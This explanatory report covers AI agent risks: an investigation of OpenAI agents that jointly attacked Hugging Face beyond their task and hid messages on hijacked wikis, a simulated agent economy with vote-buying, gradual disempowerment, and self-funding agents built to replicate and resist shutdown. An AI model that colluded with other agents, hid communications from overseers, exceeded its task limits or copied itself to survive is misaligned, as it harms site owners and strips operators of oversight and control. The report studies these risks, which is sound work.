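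The wish for a passing score doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own task but could teach the others something. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressured them to volunteer. One agent with a very large budget hesitated before agreeing. Many of the volunteers believed that the scorer would fail them anyway, so they may have sacrificed less than it seems. A researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took orders from one another. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

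Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. More often, agents noted the objection and carried on. One reasoned that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing the same thing. Across all the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that alerted anyone.

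Inconsistent refusals are a weak safeguard in a large group. If a model refuses to join an attack 90 percent of the time, a single agent will usually stay out of it, but about a hundred in a group of a thousand will join. Any one of a thousand agents could also have raised the alarm, so a small tendency to report trouble might have ended the attack, but these agents had almost no such tendency.

### How far to trust the investigation

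Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could examine, and almost everything they reviewed dates from 7 to 13 July. Their scope excluded the events in May, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the effectiveness of the company's safeguards. They had no access to the research model that did most of the work, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from the published report.

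Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free credits to run AI analysts because there was far too much material for three people to read. The analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. The researchers did not catch Sol lying to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

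Wijk and colleagues were also cautious because they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They acknowledge that this influenced some of their decisions during drafting and redaction.

The basic counts and the order of events are more reliable than the account of motives, which depends heavily on what the AI analysts selected and summarised. OpenAI's report describes the same main events, but it drew partly on the investigation, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

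### A warning shot or a badly run test?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident a major warning shot. Six months earlier, the typical publicly known case of cheating was a single agent that edited a test or opened an answer file. In this incident, more than a thousand agents worked on projects that lasted longer than any single agent. Writing in a personal capacity in late August, Cotra expected that within six months agents would be able to keep a hidden rogue deployment running inside an AI company. Cotra thought another jump of this size in cooperation and ambition could also give them the motive to try.

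OpenAI puts more weight on the test conditions. The models ran without the cyber safeguards, system prompts and automatic review that the company uses in its products, and OpenAI states that its production guardrails would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. This is the company's own judgement. It is relevant to the risk from OpenAI's products but has little bearing on the risk inside a laboratory, where researchers switch safeguards off on purpose. The commentary *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* argues that OpenAI is wrong to regard the problem as mostly prosaic.

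Others thought the reaction was overdone. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay published before the investigators' report, argued that little about the hack was new. That argument is more convincing about the hacking than about the cooperation, which the investigators had not yet described in detail. Some also objected to the word "rogue" because the agents were only cheating at the job they had been given. This objection fits the agents' focus on the score, but it fits less well with their instructions to use only the specified flaw.

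The incident is indirect evidence about agents that are trying to make money. OpenAI's agents had no economic goal, and they didn't have to earn anything because OpenAI paid for their computing. They also ran on one company's machines, which is presumably why so many could stop at the same moment. If a thousand agents each had a different operator, there would be no single way to shut them all down.

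### Messages on a German wiki

OpenAI's agents had also been using other people's websites to exchange messages. On 4 September 2026, the Reuters reporters Seetharaman and Satter reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that a swarm of these agents had taken over DseWiki, a small German wiki for programmers. The German news agency dpa similarly reported, in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *OpenAI-KI missbrauchte deutschsprachiges Wiki für Austausch*, that thousands of posts had flooded the wiki as the agents secretly passed information to one another.

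Reports of the episode differ. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, reports more than 15,000 edits between May and June, undetected until late August. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* reports 15,000 to 18,000 edits over three months and adds that the agents fought the site's moderator to keep their posts up. If so, the moderator had noticed the posts, and "undetected" probably means that nobody had publicly traced them to OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledged the episode and called it a misalignment incident, but Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, reported that the company had kept quiet for weeks.

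Evidence about other websites is weaker. On 9 September, Satter and Seetharaman reported in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that researchers had found more than ten others. The next day, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described a group of volunteers, the Swarmchasers, who had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of these finds were a handful of posts, much of the evidence had not been independently confirmed, and OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. The volunteers could read what the agents had written but usually could not tell who was running the agents.

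### Trade and votes among agents that can run out of energy

Agents that have to pay their own way might behave differently from OpenAI's. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, tested this in 24 small simulated worlds, each with six identical agents running on either GPT or DeepSeek models. An agent started with 38 units of "energy" and dropped out when it had none left. Its balance changed each day as follows:

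energy tomorrow = energy today − 3 − 0.08 × model calls + pay for work + transfers received − transfers sent

An agent that earned nothing would therefore last less than 13 of a world's 25 days. The only way to earn was to solve up to three hacking puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. The agents could send messages, transfer energy and vote for a leader, but Zhang and Shang did not tell them to trade, compete or help each other.

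In a preliminary world with no paid work, the agents posted 76 public messages and transferred nothing. In the 12 main worlds, which had paid work, they made 86 transfers, including 18 loans. Of 34 transfers to agents that could not pay the next daily charge, 32 gave the recipient enough to pay it. This help did not keep the worlds going for long. The agents solved only 62 puzzles across the 12 worlds and lasted about 11 days on average.

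In half of these worlds the elected leader decided who got the puzzles, while in the other half the elections were the same but the puzzles were assigned at random. Inequality in work and energy, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.085 higher where the leader assigned the puzzles, and leaders gave themselves more of the work. They also left fewer days with no work assigned, and the longest periods that any agent went without work were shorter. Some candidates traded work for votes. One promised another agent a puzzle in return for its support, won the election, gave the work to others and later admitted breaking the promise.

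Zhang and Shang then changed the conditions in 12 more worlds. Removing the instruction to survive made little difference to how often agents rescued one another. But when running out of energy no longer had consequences, transfers fell from 41 to 1 across four matched pairs of worlds, while the agents made 36 promises of access to work and contested 89 elections. Zhang and Shang conclude that the agents' political activity shifted from keeping one another alive to controlling the work.

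Zhang and Shang's figures for each model suggest that the apparent shift from transfers to promises combines two models that reacted differently, with only two worlds for each. Nearly all of the drop in transfers came from the GPT worlds, where promises did not increase. All of the extra promises came from the DeepSeek worlds, where agents had already been making hardly any transfers. The result for leaders with real power is based on more worlds and pointed in the same direction for both models, but it only just met the statistical threshold set in advance.

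Zhang and Shang supplied the elections and the means of transferring energy, and the agents added lending, rescues and the sale of votes. An operator who gives a group of agents a shared budget and lets one of them assign the work would be creating much the same starting conditions.

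## Can control be lost while every agent still has an owner?

OpenAI owned every agent that attacked Hugging Face and could have shut them all down if it had noticed in time. Some researchers worry about a slower process in which no agent breaks out or disobeys. Each firm lets agents make more of its decisions, and checks fewer of those decisions, because it gains by doing so. Every agent still has an owner who can shut it down, but together the firms create a market that none of them can follow or stop.

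### How firms come to check less

Suppose two shops that sell refurbished phones use AI agents to buy stock, and wholesalers sell each batch to the first buyer that accepts the price. In one shop, a manager takes twenty minutes to approve each purchase. The other shop's agent buys in seconds and gets most of the good batches. To keep up, the first shop might let its agent spend up to $500 without asking, then $5,000, and eventually have the manager read only a weekly summary. Each step is sensible if the agent's record is good.

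A good record also makes careful checking more expensive. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Bastani and Cachon that the cost of motivating people to oversee an AI system properly becomes prohibitive as the system gets more reliable. Suppose checking a purchase takes 50 cents' worth of a reviewer's effort, and the shop pays a bonus for each mistake caught. A $5 bonus makes checking worthwhile if one purchase in ten is a mistake, but the bonus has to be $5,000 if only one in 10,000 is.

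Agents owned by firms may also outnumber those without an operator. A commenter on the forum post *The Agentic Clusterfuck* argued that firms get cheaper computing and already have business contacts, so their agents would undercut independent ones.

### Why both shops drop approval

Suppose the two shops share $100,000 a month in profit before the cost of oversight, and human approval costs each shop $10,000. They split the business equally if they have the same policy. If only one drops approval, its speed wins it 70 percent. Unchecked agents also do damage, for example by buying stolen phones, which makes customers distrust both shops. Each shop that drops approval causes $30,000 of damage a month, and half of that falls on its rival. The monthly profits, in thousands of dollars, are then:

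| | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps approval** | A 40, B 40 | A 5, B 55 |
| **A drops approval** | A 55, B 5 | A 20, B 20 |

If B keeps approval, A earns 55 instead of 40 by dropping it. If B drops approval, A earns 20 instead of 5 by dropping it too. A therefore drops approval whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which they end up with 20 each although both would prefer 40.

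The trap depends on who pays for the damage. If each shop had to pay for everything its own agents did, neither would gain by dropping approval. If ten shops shared the damage equally, each would bear only a tenth of what it caused, so the temptation to drop approval would be stronger.

The table covers only one month. If B responded to A's decision by dropping approval too, A would gain $15,000 once and then lose $20,000 every month. Two shops that can see what each other is doing might therefore both keep their checks. This is harder with fifty shops, or when other shops can't tell a manager who reads everything from one who clicks "approve" without reading.

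Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas found a similar trap in a mathematical model of layoffs. A firm that automates a task saves an amount s, but the worker who loses the job spends less, which costs the whole industry ℓ in sales. With N identical firms, only ℓ/N of that loss falls on the firm that automated. If k measures how quickly further tasks become harder to automate, then:

share of tasks each firm automates = (s − ℓ/N) / k

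share that would maximise the firms' combined profits = (s − ℓ) / k

In their illustrative case, s is 70 percent of a wage and ℓ is 35 percent. Two competing firms would then automate 1.5 times as much as is best for them jointly, and a large number of firms would automate twice as much as is best for them jointly. A voluntary agreement would not hold, because each firm gains by breaking it. Of the six policies they examined, only a tax on automation fully solved the problem.

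This is a theoretical model of jobs, not directly of oversight. Its logic applies to oversight only when much of the harm falls on people other than the agent's owner. If an agent might empty its own firm's bank account, the owner has a good reason to keep checking it.

### Markets that no single owner can stop

In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms reacting to one another contributed to a 15-minute fall that took about $1 trillion off American share prices. Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva describe it in a 2025 essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Each algorithm had an owner who could have switched it off, but that would not have stopped the others. The futures exchange in Chicago could pause trading for everyone, and prices recovered soon after it automatically did so for five seconds.

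When agents trade by email or through thousands of websites, there is no exchange that could pause them all. Boulanin and colleagues add that no framework requires or enables AI companies to test how their agents behave with other companies' agents.

The job market may already contain a milder example. *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup*, a list of possible warning signs, quotes an article in The Atlantic about young people who use ChatGPT to write job applications. Employers use AI to filter the large number of applications that result, and applicants who never reach an interview send even more. Neither side can end the cycle alone, because an employer that switched off its filter would have to read every application, and an applicant who wrote each letter by hand would send fewer than everyone else. This is one journalist's account, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show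 how common it is.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) make the best-known version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, also presented as a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML. They argue that people could lose their influence over society through small improvements in AI, even if no AI system seeks power.

Their main claim is that institutions serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, and partly because they have needed people. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers, who can strike or resign. If AI can do this work better and more cheaply, institutions can prosper without keeping people content. Firms and governments that don't replace people with AI will lose ground to those that do.

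Kulveit and colleagues also argue that when people lose influence over the economy, the state or culture, this can weaken their influence over the other two. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their profits to lobby against taxes, while AI-generated media persuades voters that this is fair. People usually rely on one of these systems to correct another, so losing influence over all three could become irreversible.

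In the phone market today, a shop owner who wants to sell dangerous batteries needs people to order them, fit them and answer complaints. Any of these people can refuse or call an inspector. If agents do all three jobs, only their training, which is imperfect, might make them refuse or report the sale. Agents can hire people for the remaining physical work, but a courier who sees only a sealed box has little reason to object. If the agents spend more of the shop's money on other agents' services, less of the market depends on satisfying people.

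Taking people out of a decision can also be an improvement, because officials with the discretion to refuse a bad order can also use it to take bribes. *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup* reports that Albania appointed an AI system called Diella as a government minister, apparently hoping it could gradually take over public procurement and reduce corruption.

People could begin to lose control well before agents work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, suggests that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams win business while their work reflects human values less well, the market will reward that shift even though a person is still nominally involved. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz describes a later stage in which agents with goals such as "make the most money" compete with one another,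 and the owners who give up the most control win.

*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* (2026) questions how well institutions serve people today. If they already serve people badly, the feedback that is supposed to correct them may be weaker than Kulveit and colleagues assume. People would then have less influence to lose, but the loss would be harder to notice.

### Does ownership keep people in charge?

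Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that people may stop earning wages but doubts that they would lose economic power. Some people would still own the companies and machines and receive the profits. AI systems could invest the money for them, and governments could tax AI systems' earnings. People would also remain the main consumers of culture and could reject what harmed them.

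Davidson expects power to concentrate among a few people because only a small fraction of people own much capital. Davidson guesses that extreme concentration of power and a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI are each about ten times more likely than everyone losing power after researchers have solved the technical alignment problem.

Kulveit replied under the essay that ownership and taxation depend on the state to enforce them, and that someone can keep formal power after losing real power. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs still collects British taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the money is used. Kulveit also argued that whoever produces most of the culture shapes what consumers want.

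Another commenter pointed out that English kings lost their power by force. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I, and a later revolt overthrew James II. This history fits a violent AI takeover better than a gradual one, but it doesn't affect Kulveit's narrower point that someone can keep a title without the power that came with it.

Davidson's argument gives more reason to expect that people will keep ownership than that they will keep oversight. Davidson sees no competitive reason for AI systems to own property, because a person could compete by letting them earn money "with 0 oversight". That person would get the profits but would know as little as the ticket seller who stopped reading reports. Davidson doesn't think this is necessarily bad, because well-aligned AI could make better decisions and give people more effective control over results. But models that ran simulated businesses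 in late 2026 still lied to suppliers, so a shop owner could not yet safely rely on AI being well aligned.

An owner who does notice a problem can switch the agents off. But in the payoff table, if only one shop restores approval, its monthly earnings fall from $20,000 to $5,000 and its rival's agents carry on as before, so the owners need a way to act together.

Davidson thinks this would be feasible for the most powerful people because only a few countries and AI companies matter, they deal with one another repeatedly, and truthful AI advisers could warn them where they were heading. Kulveit answered that the people at the top of a state or large company often serve the institution more than they control it, and that its AI systems would serve the institution too. Another co-author added that cooperation creates a dispute over how to divide the gains. Some leaders might also accept a bargain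 in which they stay rich for a century and their AI takes over afterwards.

Davidson, trying to make the strongest case for gradual disempowerment, also argues that one country's AI could not confirm that another's would keep a promise without inspecting how it was trained, which the second country might refuse to allow. This is a serious obstacle between rival states but a much smaller one for phone shops, because a regulator can impose the same rule on every shop in the country.

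### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. Historically, people have also organised against new technologies, fought over them and changed how they were used. Jedlička expects such conflicts to redirect or reverse the process, and thinks that the expectation of powerful AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) similarly calls the outcome a design choice, because people can still build the institutions that govern how agents trade.

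These are good reasons not to treat the process as inevitable, but weaker reasons to expect people to succeed in resisting it, because they will also face opposition. *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup* reports that about $100 million of AI industry money was going into lobbying. Davidson thinks there would be time to respond because people could study a gradual problem as it unfolds, though they would first have to be able to tell that it had begun.

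### Telling it apart from ordinary automation

Heavy use of AI is poor evidence of lost control. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of people who use AI to write all their code, which doesn't necessarily make them less powerful. The share of transactions that no person decides is more informative, but software has approved routine card payments for years. The difficulty of stopping has the same weakness, because a bank that could not return to paper ledgers next week can still change the rules its payment software follows. A clearer sign of lost control would be that people with the authority to change what agents do tried and failed, or didn't try because the consequences would be too severe.

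*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) proposes tracking "decisive coalitions", the groups that can settle a decision. Suppose a shop's large orders need approval from two of three parties: the manager, the accountant and an agent. Every pair includes a person. If a second agent replaces the accountant, the two agents can approve an order alone, even though the manager still has a vote. An agent without a vote can also gain influence by choosing which suppliers the manager sees.

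Moon and Boudreaux note that this erosion has no widely accepted measures. They recommend that organisations test whether they could return decisions to people. The phone shop could do this by running without its agents for one day every few months and recording how many orders it failed to fill. If that number kept rising because nobody remembered how to buy stock, switching the agents off would be disrupting the shop more each time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) emphasises that the loss is permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence.

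The best available figures come from Anthropic's study of how people use its agents, published in February 2026:

- About 73 percent of agent actions appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8 percent were irreversible, according to Darwin AI's *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents?*
- New users of the coding agent Claude Code let it act without approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*.
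- Experienced users did not intervene much more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

The rise fits the argument that people check less as they come to trust an agent. However, people who dislike giving up control may stop using the product before they reach 750 sessions. Nearly half of the activity was software engineering, where mistakes are relatively easy to find and undo, so the figures are weak evidence about markets where agents trade with one another.

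Being able to intervene can encourage people to delegate. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) had participants play competing firms and offered them a pricing algorithm that had learned to collude. Participants relied on it more when they could override its decisions. Prices were still lower than when people set them unaided, so delegating did not hurt customers in this experiment.

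Resilient Cyber also reports that users approved 93 percent of the agent's requests for permission. This could mean that nearly all the requests were reasonable or that users had stopped reading them. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests mixing in requests that an attentive person should reject and counting how many users approve. A commenter there warned that such a test would miss failures caused by an organisation's incentives, such as when a manager spots the problem but keeps quiet for fear of legal liability.

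## Can an AI agent pay for its own operation?

A firm that stops checking its agents still pays for their computing, so it can stop them by no longer paying. The agents that outlast a bankrupt shop owner run only until the prepaid hosting expires, but they could continue if they earned enough to renew it themselves. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) define a "self-sovereign agent" as a system that can fund and maintain itself without people. They consider such agents possible in the near term but acknowledge that no full example exists yet.

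### Four properties and four levels

A self-sovereign agent has four properties. It works without a person overseeing it in real time (operational independence). It can obtain and spend enough money to keep running without a sponsor (resource autonomy). It can move or copy itself, so that no single company or authority can easily shut it down (persistence). It can change its methods when prices, rules or markets change (adaptive capability). Qu and colleagues assume that a developer sets a goal, such as steady revenue, and that the agent keeps it, so the agent does not have to choose its own goals.

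They arrange the path to self-sovereignty in four levels:

| Level | What the agent can do | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools and carry out long tasks while a sponsor pays | The sponsor ends the program or cancels its accounts |
| 2 | Earn at least as much as it spends | The host shuts down its server, however much money it has |
| 3 | Also rent new servers and copy itself to them | Hosts remove copies faster than it makes them |
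| 4 | Also revise its own code and strategies | Hosts remove copies faster than it makes them, even as it adapts |

Level 2 requires control of money. Cryptocurrency makes this easier because any person or program with a wallet's secret key can spend its contents without a bank account or a passport. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) rejects promoters' frequent claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. A wallet lets an agent trade without a person approving each payment, but programs could already do this through ordinary financial services, and an administrator can still switch off the server the agent runs on.

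### The break-even condition

An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue over some period, such as a week, is at least as high as its operating costs:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

- E[R] is expected revenue, the average the agent would earn if it could repeat the period many times.
- C_inf is the cost of inference, which means running the model. The agent pays it per token or by renting graphics processors.
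- C_tool is what the agent pays for outside services, such as a search engine or an image generator.
- C_cloud is the rent for servers and storage.
- C_tx is the fees on cryptocurrency payments.
- C_retry is the money wasted on failed attempts and on doing the work again.

Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post in which a developer named Benavides reported that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within a week. They also cite the Chinese company MiniMax, which reports that its M2.5 model can run for about a dollar an hour in some configurations. At that rate, an agent that ran M2.5 continuously for a week would spend $168 on inference. If it earned as much as Benavides' agent, it would have about $32 left for the other four costs. However, the two figures come from different systems, and one week's earnings don't show that readers or advertisers would keep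 paying for 2,000 posts a week.

The condition also leaves out costs that any business has. An agent that sells refurbished phones has to buy the phones, refund some customers and pay the marketplace's commission. Its revenue would have to cover these costs before any was left to pay for computing.

### What freelance work might bring in

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) gives a better basis for an estimate. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI released this test in October 2025 to measure how much freelance work AI agents can do. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) recruited 358 freelancers from the platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They checked these, added some projects from elsewhere and kept 240, ranging from sound effects and logos to architectural plans and 3D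 animation. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours.

An agent receives the client's brief and the files the freelancer had, and produces its own version. Three people compare it with the freelancer's work and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least equally good. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate. Qu and colleagues cite the RLI as a demonstration of agents completing projects on Upwork, but no client has paid for any of the agents' work.

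The best agent in the first round, Manus, passed 2.5 percent of projects. It mostly failed the others for basic reasons. Some agents delivered corrupted files, and one produced an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Early reports such as The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave 16.1 percent. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that American export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects. The 15.8 percent figure matches 38 passes out of 240, so the Center presumably finished the remaining projects and Fable 5 passed three of them.

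Some of the improvement came from more generous conditions. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first agents had an hour per project, and Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists a budget of up to $30. Fable 5 had up to 24 hours and $150. The newer agents also worked with a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would, and they revised their work until this critic was satisfied or the money ran out.

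The original clients paid $143,991 for the 240 projects, or about $600 each. If an agent received the full price for accepted work and nothing for the rest, its expected revenue per attempt would be $600 multiplied by its automation rate:

| Model | Automation rate | Expected revenue per attempt | Budget limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $95 | $150 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 |
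| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $38 | $50 |

The Center set the limits high enough for most attempts to finish below them, so the average cost was lower than the figure in the last column. Fable 5 would break even if its total costs averaged $95 per attempt, and would lose $55 on an attempt that used the full $150.

### Why $95 is probably too high

Project prices varied widely. The median project paid only $200, and the projects that agents completed in 2025 were cheaper than average. Manus succeeded on about six projects worth $1,720 in total, or $287 each. If Fable 5's successes were equally cheap, it would earn an average of $45 per attempt. The price gap between the projects agents complete and the average project may have narrowed since then. The Center found that newer models did at least as well on projects that had taken people a long time as on short ones, and Brand and Burnham note that longer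 projects tended to pay more.

Agents in the RLI are also given every job, whereas a real freelancer has to find clients, compete with other bidders and give the platform a share of the fee. Brand and Burnham point out that agents in the test get all the information they need in one brief and never have to ask what the client meant or respond when the client changes their mind. The test excludes jobs that require this kind of exchange with the client.

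Failed jobs would also cost a real freelancer more than the computing spent on them. At an automation rate of 15.8 percent, about five out of six clients would get unacceptable work. Some would demand refunds or leave bad ratings that later clients would see, so the expected revenue from the twentieth job could be far below $95. An agent could open a new account under another name if the platform's identity checks allowed it.

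The agent could protect its reputation by delivering only good work, if it could tell which work was good. The Center built an AI judge, calibrated it on earlier models and used it on GPT-5.5. The judge passed 17.9 percent of the projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25 percent. An agent that relied on such a judge to plan its finances would expect $107 per attempt and receive $38. GPT-5.5 also submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, although the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed. A client might pay for such work and discover the problem later.

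The estimate is too low in one respect, because the RLI measures success across many kinds of jobs, while an agent looking for money could choose only the jobs it does well. Mazeika and colleagues found that the early successes were concentrated in audio editing, image generation, report writing and simple data visualisation. They also excluded back-end programming because it was hard to assess on their platform, and Qu and colleagues expect agents to take over that kind of work first.

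The models have also improved since July. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, satisfying an average of 65 percent of the marking scheme. This score doesn't measure the share of jobs that a client would pay for, so it can't replace the 15.8 percent in the calculation.

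### Going broke with a profitable business

Expected revenue above expected costs does not guarantee survival. Suppose each attempt costs $80 and has a 15.8 percent chance of earning $600. The agent makes an average profit of $15 per attempt and meets the break-even condition. But if it starts with $500, it can afford only six attempts before its first sale, and the chance that all six fail is

0.842^6 ≈ 36 percent.

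With $2,000, the agent could afford 25 attempts, and its chance of selling nothing would fall to about 1.4 percent. Qu and colleagues mention that an agent would need reserves to absorb such variation. A company can lend its agent money after bad luck, but an agent without an owner needs savings or a lender, perhaps another agent, as in Zhang and Shang's simulated worlds.

If someone starts 1,000 agents with $500 each, about 640 make at least one sale. Some of those would build up a reserve through luck alone, so an observer who saw only the survivors would overestimate how profitable the business was.

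### Falling costs and falling prices

Inference is getting cheaper very quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. That is a 750-fold drop, compared with about 47-fold over 18 months at the general trend.

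If prices fall at the general rate, work that costs $150 today would cost about $12 in a year. An agent that spends $150 per attempt and succeeds 15.8 percent of the time spends about $950 for each accepted project, which is more than the client pays. A year later, each accepted project would cost about $73, and an agent that could still charge $600 would make more than $500 on every sale.

Both steps of that calculation are uncertain. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured costs on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and the cost of freelance design may not follow the same trend. Cheaper models also don't reduce server rents or platform commissions.

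A larger problem is that other agents' costs would fall too. If a logo costs every agent $73 to produce, they will undercut each other until the price approaches $73, where nobody makes a profit. The client could also skip the freelancer and run the model directly. An agent earns a surplus only if it is cheaper or better than its rivals, and an agent with no company behind it may well pay more for computing than they do. Mazeika and colleagues measure this effect in the RLI as "autoflation", the percentage by which AI reduces the cost of completing all 240 projects.

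SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper in which Siddiq and Zhang followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. In the kinds of work most exposed to AI, demand fell by about 7 percent after ChatGPT's release. A freelancer's profile, education, job history and ratings became less useful for predicting who got hired, the hourly rate became more useful, and demand moved towards cheaper freelancers. A new agent may therefore find it easier to get hired without a long record, but these clients also pay less.

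OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. So demand is shifting as well as shrinking, and an agent that could adapt might follow it. But if Brand and Burnham are right that planning and verification take up a growing share of such jobs, the people who win them are paid partly to combine and check work that AI does badly alone.

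### Truth Terminal, Spore.fun and Automaton

The best-known attempts at self-funding agents come from cryptocurrency, where the value of a project's token is easy to mistake for its earnings. Many of the agents also do less than their descriptions suggest. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) surveyed more than 1,900 crypto projects labelled as AI and found most of the investment agents did not make trades on their own. On platforms with more than 17,000 agent launches, developers said the vast majority of the agents were basic connections to other software.

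Truth Terminal is a chatbot that the AI researcher Andy Ayrey created as performance art. It posted absurd and provocative messages on X and asked for money. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) reports that the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin, and that GOAT, a meme coin associated with it, reached a peak valuation of $1 billion in December 2024. That valuation is the latest price multiplied by the number of coins, and no holder of a large share could have sold at that price. By October 2025 the BBC was calling Truth Terminal a crypto millionaire (cited in Qu et al.). The money came from a donor and from speculation on a famous chatbot, and a thousand copies could not all attract the same attention, because Truth Terminal was famous for being the first.

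Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong and the company Phala Network launched on 25 December 2024, tried to build a system of self-funding agents on the same source of money. Each agent issued a meme coin, promoted it on X and paid for its computing with the proceeds. If the coin's valuation reached $500,000, the agent could create offspring with slightly altered settings. An agent that failed to reach the threshold within a set time, such as 14 days, was supposed to delete itself.

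Hu and Rong studied the project from January to April 2025 and interviewed two of its developers. The agents issued coins and reproduced as planned, and the original agent had 13 descendants over four generations. But automated traders known as snipers bought new coins the moment they appeared, which left little for other buyers and wiped out one generation. The developers wrote two rounds of defences. They also kept a switch that could terminate any agent, and X could have closed the agents' accounts.

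On 18 May 2025, only the original agent was still alive. Its wallet held $114,072, enough to pay for a great deal of computing. Hu and Rong do not break down its income and costs, so it is unclear whether it was still earning more than it spent. All 13 descendants had died within five months of the launch, even though they started with working code and help from their developers.

Automaton, which Conway Research released in early 2026, was meant to earn money from products and services instead. According to its documentation, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." Each agent has a wallet, looks for paid work, rewrites its own code and can start child agents when it has enough money. It rents servers and models from the project's service, Conway Cloud, which accepts dollar-linked cryptocurrency without identity checks, according to the crypto news site ChainCatcher.

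MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, reported nearly 6 million views for posts by the service's founder, Sigil Wen, and more than 18,000 registered agents within days. These promotional figures don't measure earnings. Wen also announced buying more servers, so a person was still paying for the machines on which the agents were supposed to support themselves.

*Surviving as an AI Agent*, a post under the name Tiphis, presents itself as the work of an agent called Fortune Cat that had run on Conway Cloud for more than 230 hours. According to the post, the agent had $7.61 in credits left and had started 371 child agents to do short tasks, all of which were dead. The post lists ways of earning money "that actually work", beginning with technical articles that attract tips, but it gives no figure for income and ends by asking for a tip. A person may have written the post or paid the agent's bills.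 It is unclear how many of the 18,000 agents ever earned anything, or how many are still running.

COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* raises another objection to the design. Automaton's rules forbid harm and require honest work, but an agent about to run out of money has an incentive to interpret them loosely. Hollbeck and colleagues' experiments with failing businesses give this objection some support. COAI Research thinks current versions are probably too weak to cause serious harm.

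### Too hard, or too rare to matter?

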